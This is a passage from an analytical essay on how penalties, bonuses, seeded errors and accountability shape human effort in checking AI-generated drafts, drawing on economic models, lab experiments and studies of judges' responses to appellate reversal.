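*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) covers the standard question of how to adjust penalties when the authorities catch only some violators. In this model, the answer is to set *L* equal to *H* divided by *d*, here $25,000, so that *d* × *L* equals the harm. This penalty does not depend on *p*, so a legislature that wanted only efficient care could set it once and keep it as AI systems improved. The legislature would have to keep raising the penalty only if it wanted the same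 effort at every error rate. Some professional duties do require constant effort. For example, a lawyer must check her citations whether the software invents one in ten or one in a thousand.

Whether checking everything is worthwhile depends heavily on *H*, the harm done by a wrong decision, which is hard to measure. If *H* is $50,000, because a family loses its home or an innocent person loses a job, checking everything is worthwhile even at an error rate of 1 percent.

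Checking need not be uniform, either. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), the optimal policy automates the cases where the AI system is confident and gives the uncertain ones to people. *p* is then much higher than average among the cases people see, so they have much more reason to check them. However, nobody checks the cases where the AI system is confident but wrong.

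### The contracting paradox

Employers can also try paying people to stay vigilant. Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the more reliable an AI system is, the more an employer must pay to keep people checking it, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* quotes Cachon as saying that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

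In the example above, suppose that the overseer gets a bonus for every correct draft instead of a penalty. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must offer a bonus of $1,000 when the error rate is 10 percent and $10,000 when it is 1 percent. The overseer collects it nearly every time, because the drafts are nearly always correct whatever she does. At the 1 percent error rate, the employer pays an average of $9,950 per draft for checking that costs the overseer $25.

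No employer would pay that. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm may instead limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. It may do so even when people and AI together would have produced the best results. The summary recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. Cachon also favours anything that makes inspection quicker. In the worked example, halving the cost of checking doubles her effort at any given penalty, provided she is not already checking everything.

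Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, ask whether a better payment scheme could avoid the problem. In their model, a worker receives AI output that is wrong with probability *p* and corrects an error with probability *q*(*e*), where *e* is the worker's effort. The employer cannot see effort and pays according to which finished tasks are correct. Each additional unit of effort burdens the worker more than the last and adds less to the chance of correcting an error. The worker knows *p*, and the payment can never be negative.

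Their first theorem covers payments that rise in proportion to the number of correct results, made to a worker who cares only about the average payment. To keep effort above some fixed minimum, the expected payment must be at least

*C* / *p*

where *C* is a constant that depends on the minimum. The second theorem covers any payment rule that never pays less for more correct results, including thresholds, random spot checks and comparisons with other workers, and it allows for workers who dislike risk. The expected payment must then be at least

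*μ*⁻¹(*C* log(1/*p*))

Here *μ* converts money into the worker's satisfaction, and *μ*⁻¹ converts it back. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the bound is *C* log(1/*p*), which grows far more slowly than *C*/*p*. If the error rate *p* falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, *C*/*p* rises a hundredfold, while *C* log(1/*p*) only doubles. But both grow without limit as *p* approaches zero, which Yin and colleagues call incentive collapse.

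The proof of the second theorem uses the fact that effort can improve accuracy only slightly when the AI system is good. If 99 percent of results are correct without any checking, perfect checking adds one percentage point. The reward must therefore rise more and more steeply as accuracy nears 100 percent, and adding up these increases gives the logarithm.

Random spot checks fail for the same reason. A supervisor who samples finished work mostly picks cases that the AI system got right, so a worker who approved them without reading them still passes.

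The impossibility theorems are less restrictive than their name suggests. The proof of the second assumes that one payment rule must work at every error rate, but an employer who knows the error rate can tailor the rule to it. At a 1 percent error rate, the employer could pay about $16,400 for a batch of 100 drafts if it contains no errors, and nothing otherwise. In the worked example, this also produces an effort of 0.5, at an average cost of just under $100 per draft instead of $9,950. A better AI system would require a larger batch, and somebody would have to determine whether every draft in it was correct. A professional reputation works a little like such a batch, since one scandal can spoil years of clean work.

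Yin and colleagues also consider only payments based on whether the final result is right, which excludes a bounty for errors caught. If the employer keeps the AI system's original draft and can confirm a correction, it can pay the overseer $10,000 for each real error she fixes. At an error rate of 1 percent and an effort of 0.5, she would collect this once in 200 drafts, an average of $50 per draft. As the AI system improves, the employer can keep the average at $50 by raising the bounty to match the rarer errors. But an overseer may not work hard today for a bounty she will probably not collect this year.

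### Certainty, severity and the ability to pay

After-the-fact challenge relies on a penalty, which is more like the bounty than the bonus for correct work because the overseer rarely pays it. With a 10 percent error rate and a $5,000 penalty, she makes an effort of 0.5 and expects to lose $50 per draft. Her effort and expected loss are the same with a 1 percent error rate and a $50,000 penalty. In either case, an extra $75 per draft would compensate her for the risk and the work. The costly form of incentive collapse depends on the assumption that payments cannot be negative, so it does not apply to an overseer who can pay any fine.

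The size of the fine grows, and there is a well-known economic argument for large fines. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) models people as committing offences when they expect to gain by it. If they care only about the expected penalty, a fine ten times as large imposed a tenth as often deters them just as well, and the state saves on police and courts. Becker concludes that the state should then push the probability of conviction towards zero and raise the fine to match. For overseers, this would mean that a low *d* does not matter as long as *L* is high enough.

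Becker knew that people with experience of the courts tended to believe that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. He showed that in his model this holds only for people who like risk, and that severity deters more for those who dislike it. He cited studies of seven types of felony in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment, and inferred that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they faced. Judges and lawyers may not resemble them. A cautious lawyer may worry about a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin, while a busy one may ignore it.

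Large fines fail more plainly when the person cannot pay them. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. If a person is liable for every accident she causes, her care rises with her assets, and with few enough assets she takes none. An overseer with $30,000 therefore ignores the last $20,000 of the $50,000 penalty and makes an effort of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Even if detection is certain (*d* = 1) and she stands to lose all $30,000, her effort will be below 0.5 once the AI's error rate falls below a third of one percent. So incentive collapse does carry over to penalties, because the overseer's assets limit what she can lose.

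Professionals can lose more than their savings. Suspension costs a lawyer future income, and Shavell mentions prison as a way to deter people who would not be deterred by losing their assets, though imprisonment is costly for society. But these losses have a ceiling too, since someone who has already lost a career can't lose it again.

Most of Shavell's remedies involve someone with more money than the person who makes the mistake. Making employers liable for their employees' mistakes helps if the employer has enough at stake and can control what the employee does. Compulsory insurance helps only if the insurer can observe how much care people take and set premiums accordingly, which is the same difficulty as in Bauer's model. Otherwise a fully insured person takes no care, although the threat of losing a modest sum would usually have produced some. The alternative in *Minimum asset requirements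 and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) is to admit only people with enough assets, but this can exclude people who ought to take part.

The overseer's calculation would change if her effort were visible. Shavell compares strict liability, under which a person pays for any harm she causes, with negligence, under which she pays only if she took too little care. Negligence gives her a stronger motive to take care, because proper care removes her liability altogether instead of only making an accident less likely. With the same 1 percent error rate and $5,000 penalty, a court might fine the overseer only if her effort was below 0.25. Meeting that standard would cost her $6.25 per draft, while the cheapest way of falling short would cost $9.75, nearly all of it in expected penalties. She would therefore meet the standard, making five times the effort she made under strict liability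 with the same penalty.

Rule 11's "reasonable inquiry" is a standard of this type, but the court must be able to tell an effort of 0.25 from one of 0.05 long after the event. Rewards for checking have the same problem. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a reward that rises with the amount of verification a worker does. In the model, the reward leads more workers to verify AI output instead of passing it on, especially those who are moderately good at spotting errors but had little reason to try. The size of the response varies widely among workers. An employer can pay such a reward only for verification it can see. Software can record that a referee opened the phone records, but a referee who knows this can open them without reading them.

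### Seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose to leave effort unobserved and change how often it pays off. The employer plants known errors in a small share of the work, which they call sentinel tasks, and pays a bonus for each one the worker corrects. If a task contains a seeded error with probability *ρ* and the bonus is *b*, the worker's effort satisfies

*ρ* · *μ*(*b*) · *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

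This is the overseer's equation with *ρ* in place of *p*. The AI system's error rate no longer appears because the bonus depends only on planted errors, whose number the employer chooses. In the worked example, planting errors in 5 percent of drafts and paying a risk-neutral overseer $2,000 for each one she corrects produces an effort of 0.5, at an average cost of $50 per draft. The effort and cost are the same whether the AI system errs once in a hundred drafts or once in a million. She doesn't know which drafts contain planted errors, so she reads them all with the same care.

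The same arithmetic applies to penalties, although Yin and colleagues write only about bonuses. An overseer who loses $2,000 for each planted error she misses has the same incentive as one who gains $2,000 for each one she catches. The employer knows about every planted error, so it is certain to detect a miss, and most professionals could pay $2,000. To get the same effort from her at an error rate of 1 percent and a detection rate of 20 percent, an appeal court would have to threaten a penalty of $50,000.

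Yin and colleagues tested their scheme in simulations that used survey and protein data. The scheme, combined with a method for choosing which items to send to human labellers, reached a given statistical precision with roughly 70 to 80 percent less money than the alternatives. The simulated labellers made as much effort as the model predicted, or in one variation a quarter to three-quarters of it. The results therefore show what the scheme would save if people respond roughly as the model predicts, but not whether people do respond that way.

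The scheme fails if overseers can recognize the planted errors. An overseer's effort depends on how likely she thinks it is that an ordinary-looking draft contains one. If she puts this at 1 percent when it is really 5 percent, her effort on ordinary drafts falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and if she can always spot a planted error before doing any work, it falls to zero. Yin and colleagues suggest that an employer either alter correct AI output or reuse real mistakes that somebody caught in the past. Altering output is easy to do on a large scale but may produce errors that look artificial. Real mistakes look authentic, but their supply shrinks as AI systems improve, and old mistakes may not resemble current ones.

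Crude planted errors can still be useful in work like proofreading, where errors are hard to find but easy to fix. A reviewer has to read the page to find a planted error, and she may come across a real one as she reads. But she will learn what kinds of error are planted. If they are all false citations, they give her a reason to check citations but not to check whether the draft left out a phone record.

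An insurer or benefits agency could use the scheme most easily, because it controls the software, handles thousands of similar files and can hold back a decision with a planted error until someone has removed the error. A law firm could plant an invented case in a junior lawyer's draft, but it would have to make sure the case was removed before filing.

Planting errors to test overseers would be much harder in courts. A judge or referee who held the hearing would recognise a file from another case at once, so the error would have to go into the draft for a live dispute. If she missed it and the safeguard failed, a litigant would lose because of a test. An administrator would also have to run the tests and keep the scores, and judges could reasonably object to giving that person power over them. In arbitration, the parties would have to agree to let an outsider tamper with drafts in a private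 process they are paying for.

Seeding also requires someone to know the right answer in advance. That is possible for a quotation, a date or a missing document, but in a contested case nobody knows the right answer to the main question, such as which witness to believe, until the judge decides it. A court could therefore use seeded errors to check whether a judge had compared the draft with the file, but not whether she had thought about the case.

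## Laboratory and online experiments on accountability and reliance on AI

Fines, bonuses and seeded errors improve checking only if people respond to them roughly as the models predict. This is hard to test on judges, because no comparable group works without appeals and nobody can measure judges' effort directly. Feess and Sarel therefore designed a laboratory version of their model in which students play the judge.

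### A court made of students

The 2015 design called for about 150 students playing in pairs. One student could take €2.40 that would otherwise go to a charity. The other, the judge, could pay €0.80 to make a computer more likely to reach the right result, which was to punish a student who took the money and spare one who didn't. The instructions avoided words such as "judge" and "crime". Judges earned nothing for a right result, so they had a financial reason to pay only if a reversal would cost them money.

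Each judge chose whether to pay for higher accuracy under three sets of rules. Under the first, the computer's result was final. Under the second, half of the results went to an appeal, which the computer also decided. The third added a €1 loss for the judge if the appeal reversed the result. As in the earlier numerical example, paying raised the judge's accuracy from 50 to 70 percent, and for some judges it also raised the appeal's accuracy from 70 to 90 percent.

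Paying 80 cents for the effort lowers a judge's chance of reversal by four percentage points if the appeal's accuracy is fixed and by eight if it is not. With a €1 fine for reversal, this saves her at most 8 cents on average, so a judge who cares only about money never pays. A judge who cares about the result should pay if a right result is worth enough to her, and the table shows how much it must be worth.

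| Rules | Appeal always right 70% of the time | Judge's effort raises appeal accuracy to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | €4.00 | €4.00 |
| Appeal, no fine | €8.00 | €4.00 |
| Appeal, €1 fine for reversal | €7.60 | €3.60 |

By this calculation, the fine should hardly matter next to the free riding visible in the first column, where an appeal doubles the figure.

Yet Feess and Sarel found that losses from reversal increased effort. If the stakes stayed as planned, the expected fine was only 4 to 8 cents, too little money to have persuaded many people. They may have disliked being overruled. That would be encouraging for the use of later challenges, because real judges usually lose no money when they are reversed.

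The students' task was much simpler than an overseer's, though. They knew exactly how likely an appeal was and how much their effort would help, and they made that effort by giving up some money. An overseer has to guess at both, and her effort is reading one more file when she is tired.

### Errors behind an automated aid

Early research on automation in aircraft studied attention of that kind. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates spent a little over an hour on a simulated flight task. They had to keep a moving target centred while responding to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response.

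The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Psychologists call it an omission error when a person overlooks a problem because the machine has not flagged it. The referee who signs a draft that leaves out Dana Reyes's phone record makes the same kind of error.

On six occasions the aid also recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted. Following the aid in these cases was a commission error. The students knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid could be wrong, but they made this error 3.92 times out of six on average, and only one student never made it.

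The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. By the earlier calculation, an overseer who overestimates the error rate should check more than she needs to, but these students still missed two in five of the events that the aid left out. Doubting a machine is evidently not enough to make people check it, at least when another task competes for their attention. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

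Skitka and two colleagues, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, also tested whether accountability reduces such errors. Accountability here means expecting to have to justify one's choices or performance to someone else. Burdick and co-authors reported in 1996 that it reduced automation errors. In an experiment Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites that experiment as evidence that accountability for accuracy reduces over-reliance on machines.

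In a small 1998 simulator study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on performance. But the pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

Pilots already answer to airlines and regulators, so the experimenter's request may have added little, and the study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. The link between felt accountability and checking is only a correlation, since a conscientious pilot may both check more and feel more responsible. Judges and lawyers resemble the pilots more than the students, because they too come to the task with a professional conscience and some fear for their reputation.

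Accountability in these experiments also differs from the threat of appeal. A student who expects to justify her performance will have to do so however well she does, whereas an overseer has to justify her work only if she misses an error and somebody notices and pursues it.

### Effort when the AI system is confident

Later experiments measured how people's effort changes as AI systems become more accurate. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found in a 2022 experiment with recruiters that more precise AI assessments reduced their effort by nearly 40 percent. Effort fell so much that the recruiters made more accurate decisions with a less precise AI system.

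Agarwal and colleagues found a milder effect in an online fact-checking experiment. In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged whether 30 statements were true, with the help of an AI system that gave the probability that each was true. They received 35 cents for every statement they classified correctly, and accurate answers also improved their chances in a lottery for $20. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the system's probability indicated certainty than when it was 50 percent.

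Part of that gap may not be due to the AI system, because Agarwal and colleagues found signs that the statements it was confident about were also somewhat easier for people. The second stage gives a cleaner comparison, because the same participants judged some statements with the system's probability shown and others without it.

When participants could see the probability, they consulted outside sources for 63.0 percent of statements, compared with 69.4 percent without it, and spent 44.6 seconds on each statement, compared with 48.3. Unlike in Dell'Acqua's experiment, this lower effort came with better performance, as participants classified 72.3 percent of statements correctly with the probability and 68.9 percent without it.

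These participants made a good deal of effort even when errors were very rare, whereas the overseer's calculation predicts almost none. The system's probabilities were calibrated (statements it rated 90 percent likely to be true were true about 90 percent of the time), and participants knew this. So when the system was certain, a participant who wanted only to earn money should have accepted its answer at once, but people still spent more than half as long on those statements as on the most doubtful ones.

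The extra work didn't help. Participants were less accurate than the AI system alone whenever it rated a statement less than 33 percent or more than 69 percent likely to be true. They overruled the system too often, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. An overseer who did the same would add errors to good drafts, and a stronger threat of challenge might make this worse if it led her to change more of them.

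Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment in 2024 with GPT-4o. They then estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI system. That estimate applies to short factual statements, whereas a benefits claim can depend on evidence the system was never given, such as how a witness answered a question.

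### Paying people to be right

Agarwal and colleagues paid everyone by the same rule, so their results cannot show whether a larger reward would have made people more careful. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) varied the reward. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each participant checked ten tables, of which only the last seven counted towards the score. Four of those seven came with a wrong figure.

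All participants earned £1.95. Just before they started, half also learned that the most accurate 10% would receive a further £0.75. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

One explanation is that the bonus was too small. It was worth 7.5 pence to the average participant, less than 4 percent of the basic pay, and participants couldn't tell what score they needed to win it. Another is that more effort would not have helped much. Participants caught 82 percent of the errors that looked like typing slips, about 77 percent of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31 percent of the errors they could recognize only if they understood the reporting rules. Beck and colleagues suspect that many participants were already doing their best.

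The same limit applies to legal work. The threat of reversal gives a referee a reason to compare the draft with the file, and she can spot a missing phone record if she does. The threat won't help her recognize a misread precedent in an area of law she doesn't know, unless it also leads her to look up the case.

Marcoccia and colleagues found a much clearer response to incentives of 10 cents per question. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI tool, and the researchers had chosen questions that it almost always got wrong. In three of the experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

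The table gives the results of two of these experiments. In one, participants saw the tool's advice only if they asked for it, and in the other it appeared automatically.

| Group | Declined (advice on request) | Correct (advice on request) | Declined (automatic advice) | Correct (automatic advice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 35% | 27% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 39% | 27% |
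| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 1% | 7% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 7% | 14% |

The share of wrong answers is 100 minus the table's figure. Among people with access to the tool, small sums of money reduced this share from 87 to 76 percent when advice came on request, and from 92 to 79 percent when it came automatically. The money also reduced how often people asked for advice, from 5.27 to 4.53 times out of six.

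But most of the harm remained. With money at stake and automatic advice, participants lost an average of 39 cents over the six questions, though they could have avoided any loss by declining every question. People without the tool gave far fewer wrong answers, whether or not they stood to lose money.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the tool's advice cannot have been sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants had little way of knowing that. Someone who assumed the tool was about as reliable as AI systems usually are had good reason to follow it, even with 10 cents at risk. The experiments show how people behave when a tool fails in a way they don't expect, and an overseer's job is to notice such failures.

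Confidence may be part of the reason they don't notice. In one experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, access to the tool raised the average rating from 30 to 76, although it made the answers worse. When money was at stake, the average was 38 without the tool and 74 with it. People who are that sure have little reason to look further, even if they would be penalized for a mistake. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), in which people who consulted an AI system that made errors became less accurate and more confident, and incentives did not eliminate the effect.

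The two payment schemes differed in more than size. Beck and colleagues offered a prize for outperforming other participants, so catching one more error might earn a participant nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues attached money to every answer. How often they mentioned the stakes may also have mattered. When they announced the stakes only at the start, participants became more accurate but were no more willing to decline. When they repeated the stakes before every question, participants also declined more often. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment with the single announcement also asked for confidence ratings, which may have encouraged guessing. Still, nobody reminds a referee before each signature that a court may review the decision, and months may pass between reversals.

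### The cost of disagreeing

Besides money, Beck and colleagues varied how participants rejected a figure. Half could do it with a click, while the other half also had to type in the correct figure. Those who had to type let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures.

Overall accuracy did not fall in *Bias in the Loop*, although the abstract of the published version emphasizes the additional missed errors. Accuracy was 68 percent with the typing requirement and 66 percent without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra step made people less likely to disagree with the AI, and whether that is bad depends on which mistake does more harm. In a benefits office, missing an AI system's wrongful denial may leave a family unable to pay its rent, while an unnecessary second look at a sound denial takes some staff time.

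Under Nevada's plan, a referee who disagreed with a draft had to revise it and face an inquiry into the discrepancy, which is far more burdensome than typing a number. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that this would lead even referees who mean to be careful to make fewer corrections.

An agency could even out the effort by requiring the same work whether or not a referee agrees with the draft. For instance, she could have to enter the key dates from the file before she sees the draft. Beck and colleagues did not test this, and it would use up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

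In the same experiment, participants' attitudes to AI and automation were more strongly linked to performance than either money or typing was. Some participants had answered questions about these attitudes a week before the task. The sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. This is a correlation, and attitudes were known for fewer than half of the participants. If it holds for professionals, an agency might gain more by choosing its reviewers carefully than by threatening the ones it has.

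### Rewarding the work or the result

An overseer can be held accountable for the outcome (whether her decision was right) or the process (how she checked the AI's output). An appeal mostly concerns the outcome, while Rule 11's "reasonable inquiry" is a standard for the process. A process standard seems fairer and more informative, because even a careful person sometimes misses an error and a careless one is usually right when the AI system is good. But people can fake the visible signs of care, like the referee who opens the phone records without reading them.

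*When Thinking Pays Off* reports an experiment in which this happened. Its 180 participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 blurred images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw an AI system's answer and a rough indication of its confidence. They could accept the answer or go to another screen to classify the image themselves.

One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third group earned 3 pence, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence available only where the AI system had low confidence. Maximum earnings were the same in all three groups.

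| Result | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI system's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers where people usually beat the AI system | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed, on average | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

With the fixed bonus, people accepted the AI system's answer without solving the image about a quarter as often as before (first row), but many instead clicked through to the second screen and entered the answer that the AI system had just shown them. They were no more accurate, and they finished more images than the group without a bonus, which would be surprising if they had solved nearly all of them. Such matching answers occurred at a rate of 45 percent with the fixed bonus and 17 percent without one. Some of the matches must have been honest agreement, but participants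 also wrote that they chose to "solve" images to collect the bonus.

The targeted bonus seems to have done better, because it drew effort to the images where the AI system was likely to be wrong. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a test statistic of 5.04 for the overall gain of one percentage point, well above the conventional threshold of about 2. But with 60 people in each group and a standardized difference of 0.09, the usual formula gives about 0.5. Even the gain of seven points on the images where people usually beat the AI system is below the threshold by that formula. The drop in acceptance is large enough to exceed the threshold easily by either calculation.

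The experiment is good evidence that people will perform a visible step when paid to, but it does little to show that the step improves their decisions. A court that asked lawyers to certify that they had checked every citation would have the same problem, because lawyers could sign without checking more carefully.

The older accountability studies do not settle whether it works better to hold people accountable for process or for outcomes. The students who made fewer errors had to answer for outcomes, either their accuracy or their overall performance. The pilots who made fewer errors also felt responsible for the process, but the experiment had not assigned them that responsibility. None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to answer for how they checked an AI system's work and others to answer for whether they got it right.

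A process standard might work better if the required step were hard to fake. A form could require the referee to name the document that contradicts the draft or, if none does, the document that supports its central finding. She could still copy the answer from the draft, so the form would have to ask for something the draft doesn't contain.

### Penalties and the chance of being caught

In the models, a bonus for catching an error and an equal fine for missing it give the same motive. People may respond to the two differently, but these experiments can't show whether they do. Marcoccia and colleagues combined gains and losses in one scheme, while Beck and colleagues and *When Thinking Pays Off* used only rewards. Feess and Sarel isolated a penalty but had no matching reward to compare it with.

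These experiments also do not vary the chance that an audit, a complaint or a lawsuit will expose an error that a person missed while checking an AI system's work. That chance, *d* in the overseer's calculation, is the central quantity in after-the-fact challenge. In the film experiments every wrong answer cost 10 cents, as if *d* were 1. The laboratory court made the penalty uncertain, but it kept the appeal rate at one half throughout and involved no AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* describes the role of incentives in human-AI collaboration as "largely unexplored".

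The tools in these experiments also made errors far more often than a good AI system does. More than half of the figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, as was nearly all of the film advice. Skitka's aid, which failed to announce 6 percent of events, comes closest to ordinary use. A penalty has less effect when errors are rare, so the 10-cent stakes used by Marcoccia and colleagues might have achieved much less if the tool had been wrong once in a hundred questions.

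Researchers have a practical reason for using so many errors. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a higher risk of audit raises the share of errors people catch from 50 to 60 percent, they would need about 390 errors in each group. That takes about 680 items per group if four in seven are wrong, as in the emissions tables, but about 39,000 if one in a hundred is wrong, for example 390 people reading 100 drafts each. Planting more errors makes the experiment cheaper, but it also gives participants more reason to check than they would have with a good AI system.

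## How trial judges respond to reversal and to closer review

Court records show how professionals behave when a real reversal is at stake, which experiments with students and online workers cannot. But judges who are often reversed probably differ from their colleagues in other ways too, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of reversal. The better studies avoid this problem by using lotteries that courts already run, or changes in the law that affected many judges at once.

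### Norwegian judges after a reversal

Bhuller and Sigstad (2025), in *Feedback and Learning*, linked Norwegian trial courts' decisions in criminal cases to their outcomes on appeal to find out whether judges sentence differently after a reversal. Suppose a judge gives a burglar community service and the appeals court sends him to prison instead. If she imposes prison more often afterwards, the reversal may be the cause, or she may have done so anyway. Appeals courts tend to overturn unusually lenient sentences, and a judge who has just been unusually lenient will probably be closer to her own average next time.

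Two kinds of random assignment solve this problem. Norwegian courts assign cases to trial judges at random, so the cases a judge receives after a reversal should be much like those her colleagues receive. The courts also assign appeals to panels at random, and some panels reverse more readily than others. Trial judges whose sentences went to a strict panel therefore differ only by chance from those whose sentences went to a lenient one.

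Some invented figures show how the calculation works. Suppose strict panels replace a milder sentence with prison in 30 percent of appeals, and mild panels do so in 10 percent. Suppose also that trial judges who drew a strict panel later send 51 percent of offenders to prison, and those who drew a mild one send 50 percent. The strict panels' 20 extra reversals per 100 appeals raised the later use of prison by only one percentage point, so each reversal must have raised it by five points (1 ÷ 0.2).

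Bhuller and Sigstad found that trial judges changed their later sentencing in the direction of a reversal. They became more likely to impose prison in later cases after an appeals court made one of their sentences harsher, and less likely to do so after it made one milder.

The method assumes that a strict panel is fairly consistent in its strictness. If a panel were harsh on drug offences but lenient on violence, its average would be a poor guide to any one case, and the estimate could mislead. According to the abstract on BI Norwegian Business School's *Henrik Sigstad* page, Bhuller and Sigstad tested a similar assumption about trial judges in 2022, using appeals and reversals in Norway as signs of judicial error, and found no evidence against it. Sigstad has since examined more than 2,900 cases in which several judges voted on the same defendant, including cases from the Norwegian Court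 of Appeal. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) reports that designs based on randomly assigned judges held up well.

Bhuller and Sigstad also asked whether judges learn from reversals as a rational person would. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, implies that a reversal should change a judge's mind less if she already knows a lot about what the appeals court wants. A new judge who has seen two appeal rulings in borderline cases, one for prison and one against, would estimate that the court wants prison in 50 percent of such cases. A reversal in favour of prison should raise her estimate to 67 percent, because two of the three rulings now favour prison. A judge who has seen 18 rulings, nine each way, should move only from 50 to 53 percent after the same reversal.

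The Norwegian judges partly fitted this pattern. They responded more when their prior beliefs were weaker or when the reversal carried a stronger signal. But they responded more strongly than Bayes' rule prescribes, as if the experienced judge in the example had jumped to 60 percent.

This is good evidence that the judges learned to conform. If a reversal had only made them read files more carefully, they would have found reasons for prison in some cases and against it in others, and their sentences would probably not have shifted in the direction of the reversal. They may also have become more careful, but we cannot tell from a change in the share of offenders sent to prison.

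The design isolates reversals that happened because of the panel a case drew, so another panel might have let the same sentence stand. Judges still changed their sentencing in response to these reversals, and by more than a single ruling justified. Some later defendants presumably went to prison because someone else's appeal happened to draw a particular panel.

### Federal sentencing under strict and loose review

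The Norwegian judges responded to reversals that had already happened. A threat has to influence people who have not yet been reversed. Federal sentencing in the United States offers a test of this because the standard of review has changed several times while the judges' task stayed much the same.

The Federal Sentencing Guidelines, introduced in 1987, gave judges a table of 258 boxes, each containing a range of months in prison. The seriousness of the crime determines the row, and the offender's criminal record determines the column. Schanzenbach and Tiller (2005), in *Strategic Judging Under the United States Sentencing Guidelines*, distinguish two ways a judge could reach a different sentence. She could make an adjustment, which moves the case to another row, for instance because the offender played only a minor part. Adjustments depend mainly on findings of fact, so appeals courts reviewed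 them only for clear error. Or she could depart from the table, on the grounds that the case had features the Guidelines did not account for. That required a legal conclusion and exposed her to closer review. If she calculated the range properly and stayed inside it, no appeals court could overturn the sentence.

In 1996 the Supreme Court told appeals courts to defer to trial judges on departures from the federal Sentencing Guidelines, and in 2003 Congress ordered *de novo* review instead. The Court ended *de novo* review in 2005 in *United States v. Booker*, which also made the Guidelines advisory. Fischman and Schanzenbach (2011) reasoned in *Do Standards of Review Matter?* that judges who worry about reversal should follow their own views less when review is strict. Democratic appointees were more lenient than Republican appointees throughout, and the gap grew significantly under deferential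 review. Fischman and Schanzenbach conclude that the prospect of reversal constrains trial judges.

Judges appointed before the Guidelines existed were an exception. They departed from the Guidelines more often and gave shorter sentences than later appointees, and the standard of review made no significant difference to that gap. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that review constrains judges more when they respect the rules it enforces. A referee who thinks reading the file behind an AI draft is a waste of time may be just as hard to influence.

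The judges who did respond conformed by giving sentences closer to the Guidelines, which does not require reading the file more carefully. Under the mandatory system, a sentence inside the range also needed the least defending.

Closer review can also lead judges to put the same decision in a different form. Schanzenbach and Tiller found that judges relied more on departures when the appeals court above them shared their political leaning, but used adjustments to get the sentences they wanted regardless of the court's leaning. Judges who faced a hostile appeals court thus relied relatively more on adjustments, which that court examined least. One row changes the ends of the sentencing range by only 10 to 15 percent, but most adjustments are worth two or three rows. A benefits referee could similarly base a doubtful denial on a finding that the claimant was not believable, rather than on a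 reading of the statute.

In *Policing Politics at Sentencing*, Bibas, Schanzenbach and Tiller (2009) argue that the threat of reversal matters more than the reversals themselves. They propose that appeals courts review factual adjustments more closely, because judges can manipulate these most easily. They would also restrict waivers under which defendants give up their right to appeal and so remove the threat of reversal.

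### Wider gaps between judges

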